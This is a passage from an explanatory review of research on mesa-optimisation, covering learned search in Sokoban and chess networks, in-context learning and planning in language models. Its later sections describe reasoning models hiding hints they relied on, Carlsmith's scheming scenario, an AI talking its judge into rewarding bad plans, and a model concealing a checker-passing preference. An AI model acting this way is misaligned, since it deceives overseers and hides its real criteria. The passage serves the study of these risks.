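Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the competition between trails developed between about 10 million and 19 million steps into a training run of two billion. So gradient descent could reach this kind of planner early, which partly answers the worry that a half-built search brings no benefit. The change was fairly abrupt, which is closer to Wentworth's expectation than to Hobbhahn's, although overall gains from planning took longer to build up.

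### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their 2025 results show that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. The evidence that the network performs search is fairly strong. It represents competing trails, predicts where each push will put a box, drops trails that fail and selects among the rest. It doesn't score whole solutions one by one, but neither does A*. It also builds trails from both ends, which is close to how Wentworth expects efficient planners to work.

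The explicit objective is harder to find. Targets strengthen the trails that reach them and obstacles weaken the trails that hit them, so a trail's strength roughly measures its value. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to a learned value function. But training penalises every step, while a trail's strength doesn't depend on its length. The network normally takes short paths because they tend to connect first.

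Researchers set up a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7, and edited the network's memory so that each path was two squares from completion. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. This is a small, harmless example of a gap between a base objective and a mesa-objective. The two agree in ordinary play and differ only when somebody edits the network's memory.

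It's debatable whether this counts as an "explicitly represented" objective in the sense of the 2019 paper. The network can aim for targets anywhere on the board, because their positions are part of its input. Nothing in the experiments suggests that it could accept a different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes apart, so it isn't a general-purpose planner in Wentworth's sense. It also provides little evidence about which goals networks learn, because Sokoban has only one goal and the training levels give no opportunity to confuse it with another, unlike the mazes in which researchers trained a network to find cheese.

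The result supports the first view, that training can produce search that nobody built in. Training did so here under conditions that Hubinger and colleagues had listed as favourable: varied levels, a need to look ahead, and a network with memory and repeated computation. The result does little to weaken Vendrov's argument, because he had made an exception for randomised mazes, which Sokoban levels resemble, and because the DRC can continue planning from one move to the next. However, Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban network without such a memory, and in a DRC trained on a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

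The two FAR.AI studies also support the view that being an optimiser is a matter of degree. Overlapping groups of researchers examined the same network a year apart. They first leaned towards calling it a planner without search, then called it a mesa-optimiser. They learned a great deal about how it worked in between, but the new label also depends on counting the strength of a trail as an evaluation. Parts of the network's behaviour still look like heuristics. Moving the agent or an obstacle by one square can change the network's plan for no apparent reason, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain when it switches from pushing one box to another.

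### What strong chess play can show

Chess networks test the fixed-budget argument more directly, because many of them choose a move in a single pass with no memory of earlier computation. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that relies on search. The training data came from ten million games and contained 15 billion of Stockfish's evaluations of positions and legal moves. Without an external search program, one network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, though it was still weaker than Stockfish.

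This is amortisation on a large scale, since the network reproduces the results of searches that Stockfish carried out beforehand. It also confirms Shah's suspicion that a network could play very well with no external search. But it doesn't show that the network contains only heuristics. A network trained to predict what a search would find could learn to recognise the features of good positions, or it could learn to carry out part of the search itself. Training rewards only accurate predictions, and either method would improve them.

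Playing well in unfamiliar positions doesn't show that a network looks ahead either, because good judgement can also generalise. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), for instance, describes a transformer that found a famous king march played by the grandmaster Nigel Short. The transformer might have worked out the march several moves ahead, or it might have learned that advancing the king is usually good in that sort of position.

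### Look-ahead inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the tree search and studied the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Leela's developers had trained it to predict the results of tree searches by an earlier version of the engine. The network handles each of the 64 squares separately and passes information between them, so researchers can examine what it has stored on a particular square.

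Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning line of play. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500 hard puzzles. In each one, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. If the network were looking ahead, it would have to foresee this third move.

They then made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that altered the best move but hardly affected the weaker network. While Leela processed the original board, they replaced its activity on one square with its activity from the altered board. In one of the later layers, doing this to the square where the third move would land lowered the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. Even the most influential of the unrelated squares had a much smaller effect.

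One component of the network carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting the connection between those two squares would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or lower, a much larger effect than cutting the component's other 4,095 connections together. Other components follow how particular pieces move. When the third move was by a rook, for instance, stopping the rook components from using the rook's future position did serious damage in 60% of puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

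Leela passes the tests for represented moves and for edits. The test of extra computation doesn't apply, because the network always runs its 15 layers once. Vendrov had guessed that AlphaZero's network, which was trained similarly, doesn't search internally. These results don't quite refute him, since Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several lines. They also chose positions in which look-ahead was especially likely. Many of the puzzles involve sacrificing a piece that the opponent immediately takes, and the evidence was weaker for those that didn't. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues has a similar design and strength, so it may look ahead too.

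Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work. He found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe could barely detect the seventh, which seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. He also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. When he corrupted the squares that mattered for one line, the network often switched to the other. This is the best evidence so far that Leela weighs more than one continuation in a single pass. Looking a few moves deep along a few promising lines, rather than enumerating every possibility, is roughly what Wentworth's picture of search guided by heuristics would predict.

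Cruz's results also fit Hobbhahn's "complicated stack of heuristics". Leela seems to use some of the same components for the third, fifth and seventh moves, as a general procedure would. But it relies on different components depending on whether pieces land on the same square and whether checkmate is near. It may have a collection of partial look-ahead routines for different kinds of position rather than one search algorithm.

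### When the network finds the answer and drops it

Finding look-ahead in a network doesn't show how much the look-ahead controls the network's output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. Leela's playing strength rose quickly over the first few layers, stayed close to a rating of 1,000 through the middle layers and climbed to 2,268 at the end. But in many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer and then fell behind another move.

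Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles and, using the same selection rules, 23,601 that the network solved. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. A probe could still read the future moves, and interfering with them still affected the probability of the correct move, though somewhat less. The look-ahead seemed to be working normally, but something else in the network overrode its result.

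In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers give more weight to safe features of a position, such as a well-protected king, and less to threats. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity away from this weighting, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. Favouring safety is probably a good rule in most games, but here it overrode a correct calculation.

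Leela also estimates each side's chances of winning, using the same layers it uses to choose moves. Sandmann and colleagues compared this estimate for the position after the correct move and the position after the move Leela had chosen. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimated chances were better after the correct move. So the network's choice of move can conflict with its own estimate of who is winning, even in a game with one unambiguous goal.

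The weakest claim about mesa-optimisers, that some search occurs somewhere in the model, is probably true of Leela. The stronger claim, that search determines what the model does, fails in thousands of positions where Leela works out the best move but plays another. These experiments can't test the strongest claim, that one stable objective guides the search across different tasks, because Leela has only one task.

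### Search that transformers fail to learn

Researchers chose to study the Sokoban and chess networks because they already played well. Training doesn't always produce search, even on tasks that clearly call for it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find connections in graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. They could generate practically unlimited examples, so a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure.

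With the right mix of training examples, the transformers did learn to search. They searched from every point at the same time, keeping track of the set of points that can be reached from each one and enlarging these sets at each layer. This is efficient because a layer can double the distance covered. If the sets already include everything within four links of each point, the next layer can combine a point's set with the sets of all the points in it, and so cover everything within eight links. If every layer doubled the distance, ten layers would cover 1,024 links.

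This weakens one form of the fixed-budget argument. A network that can take only a few steps in series can still explore a very large space if the problem allows it to work in parallel and combine the results. The Sokoban network does something similar when it extends many trails at once. Chess allows less of this, because a position four moves ahead depends on all the moves before it.

On larger graphs, however, the transformers struggled to learn the method, and neither adding parameters nor letting them search step by step in text solved the problem. This counts against the simple expectation that search will appear once a network is big enough and the task requires it, and it fits the earlier worry about reachability. The experiments used small transformers trained only on this task, so they are weaker evidence about large models that have many other skills.

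In all of these experiments, the network receives the whole problem at the start, whether it is a board or a list of links. An agent acting in the world usually has to discover its options by trying things. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly addresses this gap with a theoretical study of transformers that must explore a hidden tree by acting in it. They are trained by reinforcement learning, without instruction about when to branch or turn back. An agent can explore such a tree without searching inside a single pass, because it can try a branch, reach a dead end and return. The delivery robot that follows rules could do the same at a closed bridge if one of its rules was to go back and take the next turning. Such a rule wouldn't help with a step the robot couldn't undo, such as pushing a box into a corner.

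## Evidence from language models

The networks that play Sokoban and chess each have one goal, and all the information they need is on the board. A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same model can translate, do sums and write verse. Researchers have found three kinds of behaviour in language models that resemble optimisation. Some models seem to fit a small statistical model to the examples in their input. Some choose a word before writing the line that leads up to it. Models trained to reason also try out ideas in writing before they answer. People have called all of these mesa-optimisation, but they are different enough that evidence for one is little evidence for the others.

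### Gradient descent inside a single pass

If a prompt gives a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, a language model will usually supply the French translation. This is *in-context learning*, in which the model adapts to a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay the same. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that transformers do this by running gradient descent on the examples.

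Their argument starts with a very simple learner, which predicts y by multiplying x by a weight W. Given N examples, its error is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)^2.$$

If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes it to (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i x).$$

An attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, can compute this sum. The layer compares the current position with each earlier one, and the result determines how much of the earlier position's content it adds. If it compares inputs by multiplying them and adds up the labels yᵢ in proportion to the results, it takes the gradient step without storing W.

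Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the new input is 3. Multiplying the new input by each example's input gives weights of 3 and 6, so the weighted sum of the labels is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. A step size of 0.4, divided between two examples, scales this to 6, which is correct. But the step size is built into the layer's parameters, so it can't suit every set of examples. With 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, the same layer would output 12, although the correct answer is still 6. Training has to find a step size that works well on average.

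The match is exact only for a simplified layer, because a standard one also rescales its comparisons so that they add up to one. A layer that could do this wouldn't necessarily learn to do it in training, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a simplified layer on randomly generated problems of this kind, with ten inputs instead of one. Its predictions almost matched those of a gradient step, even for inputs outside the training range, where both got worse. Its parameters matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand, apart from a difference in scale. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

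These networks had trained on nothing except learning from examples, so it isn't very surprising that they learned a learning algorithm. The follow-up by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used a task closer to that of a language model. The networks had to predict the next item in a sequence of number lists, where each sequence followed its own hidden rule. One-layer networks again took a single gradient step. In standard transformers with seven layers, the error fell as the sequence got longer in almost the same way as it would after seven steps of an algorithm that minimises

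$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\right\|^2.$$

Here the s terms are the items so far, and Φ is a temporary rule for getting from one item to the next. Φ exists only in the network's activity while the network processes that sequence.

The researchers then gave these networks ordinary regression examples, which the networks had never trained on. They learned from the examples, but less well than they could have. In training, every item had followed from the one before, so the first layer had learned to pair each item with its neighbour. In the list x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, this also pairs y₁ with x₂, an unrelated item. With 20 examples, 19 of the 39 pairs are spurious. This is a small example of an objective that suited training but doesn't suit a new task, though the only harm is a less accurate prediction.

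### Do large language models do the same?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that showing some transformer can learn by gradient descent does not show that training on ordinary text produces one that does. They gave LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, up to eight examples in its input, and compared it with copies trained further on the same examples by gradient descent. The outputs differed a good deal. On a test of sorting news stories, further training on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. The model needed far fewer examples when they were in its input, perhaps because it could already sort news and only had to recognise the task.

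The order of the examples also mattered more when they were in the model's input than when the model was trained on them with gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order can't matter. Even versions that take the examples one at a time were less sensitive to order than the model was when the examples were in its input.

This is good evidence against the broad claim that in-context learning is equivalent to further training. It is weaker evidence against an optimiser that fits a small model hidden inside the network. Shen and colleagues couldn't test every part of the network that might be that small model, so they tried a few likely ones. A hidden optimiser could also give more weight to recent examples, which would make the order of the examples matter.

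Some of the evidence that training installs an optimiser is weaker than it looks. Researchers had measured how similar the internal changes from in-context learning are to those from gradient descent, but *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) reports that untrained models score at least as well on these measures as trained ones. A high score therefore can't show that training has installed an optimiser. Even on artificial sequences, whether a model learns gradient descent depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to take one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it learns something else.

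Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that context affects a transformer block exactly as a small change to the block's parameters would. They also showed that one can write these changes as steps of gradient descent. This does not settle the matter, because one can write any series of changes as gradient descent on some loss. They also note that the network never carries out the update, and that the equivalence holds for any parameters, including those of an untrained network. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory but leaves models trained on language to future work.

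A rival explanation is that in-context learning depends mainly on *function-vector heads*. These are attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that carry a compact code for the task, such as "give the opposite". *Induction heads* instead find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled both kinds in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads made the models much worse at learning from ten examples. Disabling induction heads that weren't also function-vector heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters.

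On this account, the examples mostly determine which of its existing abilities a large model uses. That is closer to what Millidge calls amortised optimisation than to fitting a new model on the spot. But Yin and Steinhardt got nearly the opposite result, with induction heads mattering more, when they measured how much a model's predictions improve over a long text. In-context learning is probably several processes, and one of them could still involve something like gradient descent.

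Engineers can also build the optimiser in. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) designed a language model in which each layer of a certain type solves a least-squares problem over the text so far, using more steps for some texts than for others. Their models, which had up to a billion parameters, predicted text better than other recurrent designs and a comparable transformer, although the transformer was better at recalling details from its input. If an optimiser of this sort helps with language, it is a bit more plausible that ordinary training finds something similar. Despite its name, MesaNet's optimiser isn't a mesa-optimiser in the 2019 sense, because people programmed it.

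### Why this kind of optimiser doesn't plan

Suppose the delivery robot estimates the speed of traffic from the last ten streets it drove along, and adjusts the estimate to reduce its squared error. The robot is optimising something, but this doesn't make it prefer empty streets or any particular destination.

Similarly, the in-context optimiser can vary only Φ, the temporary rule, and it takes the text so far as given. It has no actions to choose from and no model of their consequences, and its rule disappears when the input ends. A larger system might use the optimiser's predictions to make plans, just as the robot might use its traffic estimates, but something other than the optimiser would have to do the planning.

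The learned gradient descent may not even meet the 2019 definition. The squared error is only implicit in the form of the update, not a score that the network uses, so changing the objective would mean changing the layer's parameters. The optimiser also improves one estimate instead of comparing candidates, and Vendrov wouldn't count a few such steps as search. The experiments show that training can easily produce an optimisation procedure that nobody programmed, at least in small transformers. Unless gradient steps count as search, this doesn't support the claim that some search occurs somewhere in a model. Either way, it has almost no bearing on whether search drives most of a model's behaviour.

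### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model finishing a rhyming couplet has to write a line that makes sense and ends on the right sound. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. One couplet began with a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that the model was already representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. They had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

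They tested this by changing the representation. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The comparison leading up to "rabbit" also disappeared, so the planned word had been affecting the words before it. When they added a representation of "green", the model wrote a line ending in "green", although this doesn't rhyme. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" produced the intended ending 70% of the time. This is like replacing the address stored in a delivery robot and counting how many trips go to the new one. Changing the representation had an effect only at the line break.

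Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, objected that the evidence came from a small number of examples in one closed model. They used a simpler method to test 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To switch a model from rhymes in *-ing* to rhymes in *-ight*, they calculated the difference between its average activity after first lines of each type, and added that difference at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. One model had rhymed "wing" with "where true joy will sing", and after the change it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

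Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words before the end of a line set up its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to complete what was left. All the models picked a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that all language models with at least about a billion parameters plan in this way.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if the same representation causes both the planned word and the earlier words that lead up to it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" instead of "a" because they are about to write "accountant". In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large models seldom plan far ahead. Steering them towards a word brings out more planning, especially in larger models.

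These findings can both be right. A model may represent the need for a word ending in *-ight* at the line break, then make little use of this until the last few words. Adding a strong signal at the line break shows that the rest of the model can respond to a target, but it may not usually do so. The completion test avoids this problem because it doesn't require steering, but doing better than chance is a fairly low standard.

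The model has a target here, and changing it redirects the model. This is a narrow version of the goal slot that Wentworth expects planners to have. The evidence for search is weaker. The model could recall a couple of words that rhyme with "grab it" and pick the one that fits with carrots. Nobody has shown that it composes several possible lines internally and compares them. If choosing between a few remembered words counts as search, the finding supports the weakest claim, that some search occurs somewhere in the model. The plan covers about seven words, and the model has this objective only until the line ends.

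### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) reports that a small set of neurons did much of the arithmetic in the language models studied. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and promotes the answers that fit it. One might respond when the answer falls within a certain range, and another when it ends in certain digits. A network that favoured compact algorithms might instead be expected to use the short, general procedures for addition and subtraction that children learn at school.

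No single rule has to be precise. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68. One neuron promotes answers between 150 and 180, and another promotes answers that end in 8, so 158, 168 and 178 are the most strongly promoted answers. If a third neuron promotes answers between 140 and 160, the model will output 158. It does this without borrowing a ten, and no part of the network carries out the whole subtraction.

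Anthropic's researchers found much the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that chose its rhymes in advance. To add 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses a stored fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Together they give 95. The component that stores this fact is also active in less obvious contexts, such as when the model predicts the end time of the next observation in a table of astronomical measurements. Since heuristics can be reused too, reuse alone doesn't show that a network has learned a general algorithm.

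This fits Hobbhahn's "complicated stack of heuristics" and counts somewhat against the view that training finds the shortest program. It is only indirect evidence against learned search, because small sums don't require search. The schoolbook method doesn't compare options either. But it does show that what researchers find depends on the task they study, even within one model, since Claude writes couplets differently from how it adds.

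### Search written out as text

Suppose someone asks a model to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. It might write 4 × 7 = 28 and 28 − 8 = 20, then note that neither adding nor subtracting the other 8 gives 24. It then goes back and tries 8 ÷ 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. It has generated candidates, checked them against a stated target and kept the one that passed. If the target were 25, it would check against that instead.

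*Reasoning models* produce long stretches of such text before they answer. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described training one, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate at this stage. Its score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%, its answers got longer, and it began to re-examine its earlier steps and try other approaches. Training produced this search because it led to correct answers more often, although DeepSeek did not reward search directly.

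Before the reinforcement learning, however, the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people sometimes change their minds. Gandhi and colleagues showed in 2025 how much this starting point matters. They gave two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, the same reinforcement learning on number puzzles like the one above. The Qwen model, which already checked its work and backtracked before this training, improved much more. When the researchers first trained the Llama model on examples of these habits, it caught up, even if the examples reached wrong answers.

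Both results fit what the 2019 paper suggested about human data and about whether training can reach a search algorithm in small steps. Human text seems to have supplied the first pieces, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

### Whether the model and its text count as one system

A single pass through the network may involve very little search, so it matters whether we treat the text the model writes as part of the optimiser. A simple program outside the network adds each new token to the input and runs the network again, but it doesn't generate or compare ideas, so its involvement is a weak reason to exclude the text. By contrast, when engineers draw many answers from a model and write a rule to select one, the selection is theirs. Reinforcement learning also scored R1-Zero on the results of the whole process, so the base optimiser shaped all of it, including the text. Similarly,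 a delivery robot that learned to work out its routes in a notebook would be a planner, even if it couldn't plan without the notebook.

Much of the fixed-compute objection goes away if the model and the text it writes are treated as one system. If one forward pass allows 50 serial steps, writing 10,000 tokens allows up to 500,000. The model also reuses the same parameters for every token, so a single copy of a planner could call itself on smaller problems, as Wentworth expects. Vendrov had accepted that argument only for recurrent networks.

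Text carries little information per token, though. A result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a written token, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. SHA256, the function that made the word game from the earlier debate so hard, keeps 256 bits of working memory. A model would need at least 16 tokens to write that down once, and it would have to do so many times. It would also have to be able to use the text effectively. Saparov and colleagues found that small transformers still struggled on large graphs when allowed to search step by step in text.

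### How far the text reflects the computation

If the search is in the text a model writes, researchers might be able to read the model's objective there, which they can't do with a network's internal activity. That would make this form of mesa-optimisation much easier to oversee, but the text can be a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People explain addition this way, but Anthropic's researchers had found a different method inside the model. The explanation came after the answer, so the answer couldn't have depended on it.

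Text that a model writes before its answer can mislead too. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a reasoning model had switched to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. In the rest, the model gave reasoning that led to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Maar and colleagues point out that a model which rationalises in this way must have selected the answer before writing the reasons for it. They count this as a form of hidden planning, like choosing a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Some text that looks like a search for an answer may therefore be written to reach one the model has already selected.

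In these tests, the model can reach its conclusions without the text, by adding small numbers or taking a hint. But a calculation that needs thousands of steps in series has to pass its intermediate results through the written tokens. The model can't leave this working out altogether, though it could abbreviate it heavily or write it in a way that people misread. Researchers can test how much the text matters by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes, much as others edited the Sokoban network's plans. When Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023, the effect varied widely between tasks.

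Among language models, reasoning models provide the best evidence so far for the stronger claim that search drives what a model does, but only on problems where the answer depends on the alternatives the model writes out. They offer much less support for the claim that one stable objective guides the search across tasks, because the visible target usually comes from the prompt and changes with it.

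A model's written reasoning may show the options it considers more clearly than the criterion it uses to choose between them. A delivery robot could write down three routes and say the second looks best, without mentioning that it chose by counting the yellow grit bins. Similarly, a model trained to satisfy an automatic checker might favour whichever option seemed most likely to pass, whatever the prompt asked for. It could keep that preference across tasks without ever writing it down.

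## Whether long-range or large-scale goals make learned search more likely

A preference that a model keeps across tasks might concern only the answer it is writing, or the state of the world in fifty years. People often associate far-reaching goals with search, but they can mean different things by this. Some claim that training on long tasks selects for models that search. Others claim that a model must be searching if it competently pursues a large-scale goal that training never involved, because nothing else could explain its competence. A third claim is that models which already search tend to end up with larger goals.

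### Long tasks and the number of plans

Developers are giving models longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the most its tasks can measure. These figures don't measure what goals the models have or whether they search.

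Suppose the delivery robot can turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction. A trip of 5 junctions allows 3⁵ = 243 plans, and the robot could easily store the best one for each address. A trip of 20 junctions allows 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If a closure or a new address could make almost any of these plans the best one, training couldn't tune a separate rule for each case, and a robot that works out its route on the spot seems a much better option.

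However, the same multiplication strengthens the fixed-budget argument against search, so a network that plans this far ahead needs a way to avoid considering most of the routes.

Subgoals provide one. If the robot knows three landmarks on the way, each 5 junctions from the last, it can plan four legs of 5 junctions separately, which takes only 4 × 243 = 972 plans. If it has to choose the landmarks itself, with ten candidates for each of the three, it would have to plan from 31 places (the start and the 30 candidates). That comes to 7,533 plans, still a tiny fraction of 3.5 billion.

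But subgoals help a robot that follows rules as much as one that searches. If a long trip is split into four short legs, training can store good turns for each leg, and the robot can follow them in sequence without comparing routes. Splitting the trip also helps less when the legs depend on each other. If the quickest first leg uses so much battery that the robot can't finish the last one, the robot has to consider the legs together. Sokoban is hard for the same reason, since pushing one box can make it impossible to place another.

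### How a distant outcome becomes a local score

Even a result that is a long way off can guide each choice without a long plan. Reinforcement learning often trains a *value function*, which estimates how well things will turn out from the present situation. Suppose that, for a given address, the robot keeps an estimate T of the minutes left at every junction. When it drives from junction s to junction s′ in t minutes, it can correct its estimate for s:

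$$T(s) \leftarrow T(s) + \alpha\left[t + T(s') - T(s)\right].$$

α sets the size of the correction. If the estimate at s was 30 minutes, the drive took 2 and the estimate at s′ is 25, then 27 would have been a better estimate for s. With α at 0.5, the robot lowers its estimate for s from 30 to 28.5. Over many trips, information about when the parcel arrives spreads backwards through the town, one junction at a time.

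Once the estimates are accurate, the robot can find the quickest of the 3.5 billion routes by always choosing the next junction with the lowest sum of driving time to it and estimated time left from there. It compares 3 options at each of 20 junctions, or 60 in all. Vendrov would hardly call this search. A network could also store the best turn at each junction and skip the comparison.

The estimates are reliable only while the town stays as it was in training. If a bridge closes, the junctions near it still have low estimates, because the robot learned those estimates when the bridge was open. The robot turns away from the barrier, then follows the lowest estimate back to the bridge. It might correct its estimates by driving around for long enough, but the map-using robot wouldn't need to.

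Whether a task favours learned search probably depends more on novelty and branching than on length. A train driver on a thousand-mile line makes many decisions about speed, but hardly any require comparing routes. A puzzle with an unfamiliar layout may need a search even if it takes two minutes. OpenAI Five played matches lasting tens of minutes, but Hubinger still guessed that it relied mostly on heuristics. In the 2019 toy model, a longer task favours search only if it raises N, the number of situations that need different policies.

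Long tasks do tend to involve more novelty, though. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of producing a situation that training didn't prepare the model for. The chance of at least one such situation is then 18% over 20 steps and more than 99% over 500. Training on long real-world tasks may therefore favour search, mainly because those tasks are varied.

### Long-range results without long-range plans

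Ngo pointed out in his 2020 report that humanity took over the world without anyone strategising over centuries. Many individuals expanded their influence in fairly limited ways, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further afield, and the results accumulated. Insects build complex societies with even less foresight, using instincts that evolution gave them. An observer who saw only the outcome might wrongly infer a plan in both cases.

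In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith describes a different way for short-range goals to produce long-range results. In his example, someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. They ask an AI for a plan and then for each next step. The AI cares only about the reward it gets for its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps without being able to think of them, the AI earns the most reward by suggesting steps that lead to a billion dollars.

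This AI might search a great deal, since it may have to look a year ahead to find a suggestion that a competent judge would approve, but its goal extends only to the next reward. A model can therefore plan further ahead than its goal extends, so long plans are weak evidence of a large-scale goal. The example also relies on the judge, since Carlsmith notes that if the AI can talk the judge into rewarding bad plans, the judge will get plans that look good but don't work.

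### Competence at a goal that training never contained

Suppose the delivery robot, after training only on ten-minute trips, starts trying to get as many parcels as possible delivered over the next century. It buys vans, opens depots near growing towns and lends money to a struggling rival in return for its routes. Gradient descent can strengthen a rule only if the rule affects the score, and buying a van never affected the score of a ten-minute trip. Gradient descent therefore can't have tuned rules for outcomes that training never contained. The robot must be getting from its goal to its actions in some other way, probably by predicting what various actions would lead to and choosing among them.

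This is a good argument, but it shows that search is likely rather than certain. Sometimes an agent can pursue a new goal with skills it learned in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses an experiment in which agents used keys to open boxes. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so it was useful to collect every key. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agents still competently collected more keys than they could use. They had already learned to pick up keys, so they didn't need search to collect a surplus.

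Some habits also work at almost any scale. Ngo observed that evolution gave humans short-term drives, including a drive for power, which makes it hard to tell how much of our pursuit of influence comes from reasoning about distant goals. A robot with a habit of acquiring whatever speeds up deliveries might accumulate vast resources without ever planning for the distant future. It could also rely on feedback instead of foresight, if it can see each week whether deliveries have gone up and adjust.

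Language models raise a further difficulty, because they may have learned rules for pursuing large goals from text about people buying vans, founding companies and planning for their grandchildren, without ever having pursued such a goal themselves.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose we initially give a 30% probability to our robot being a searcher, and a searcher would have a 20% chance of succeeding at the century-long project. If a robot without search would have a 1% chance, seeing our robot succeed should raise our estimate to about 90%. If stored knowledge gives a robot without search a 10% chance, the estimate should rise only to about 46%.

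### A world model is not yet a search

Competence at a wide range of multi-step goals requires a world model, at least in simple settings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that take a goal as input and choose actions to achieve it. They assumed that the world has fixed rules and a finite number of states, and that the agent can observe all of these states and get from any one to any other.

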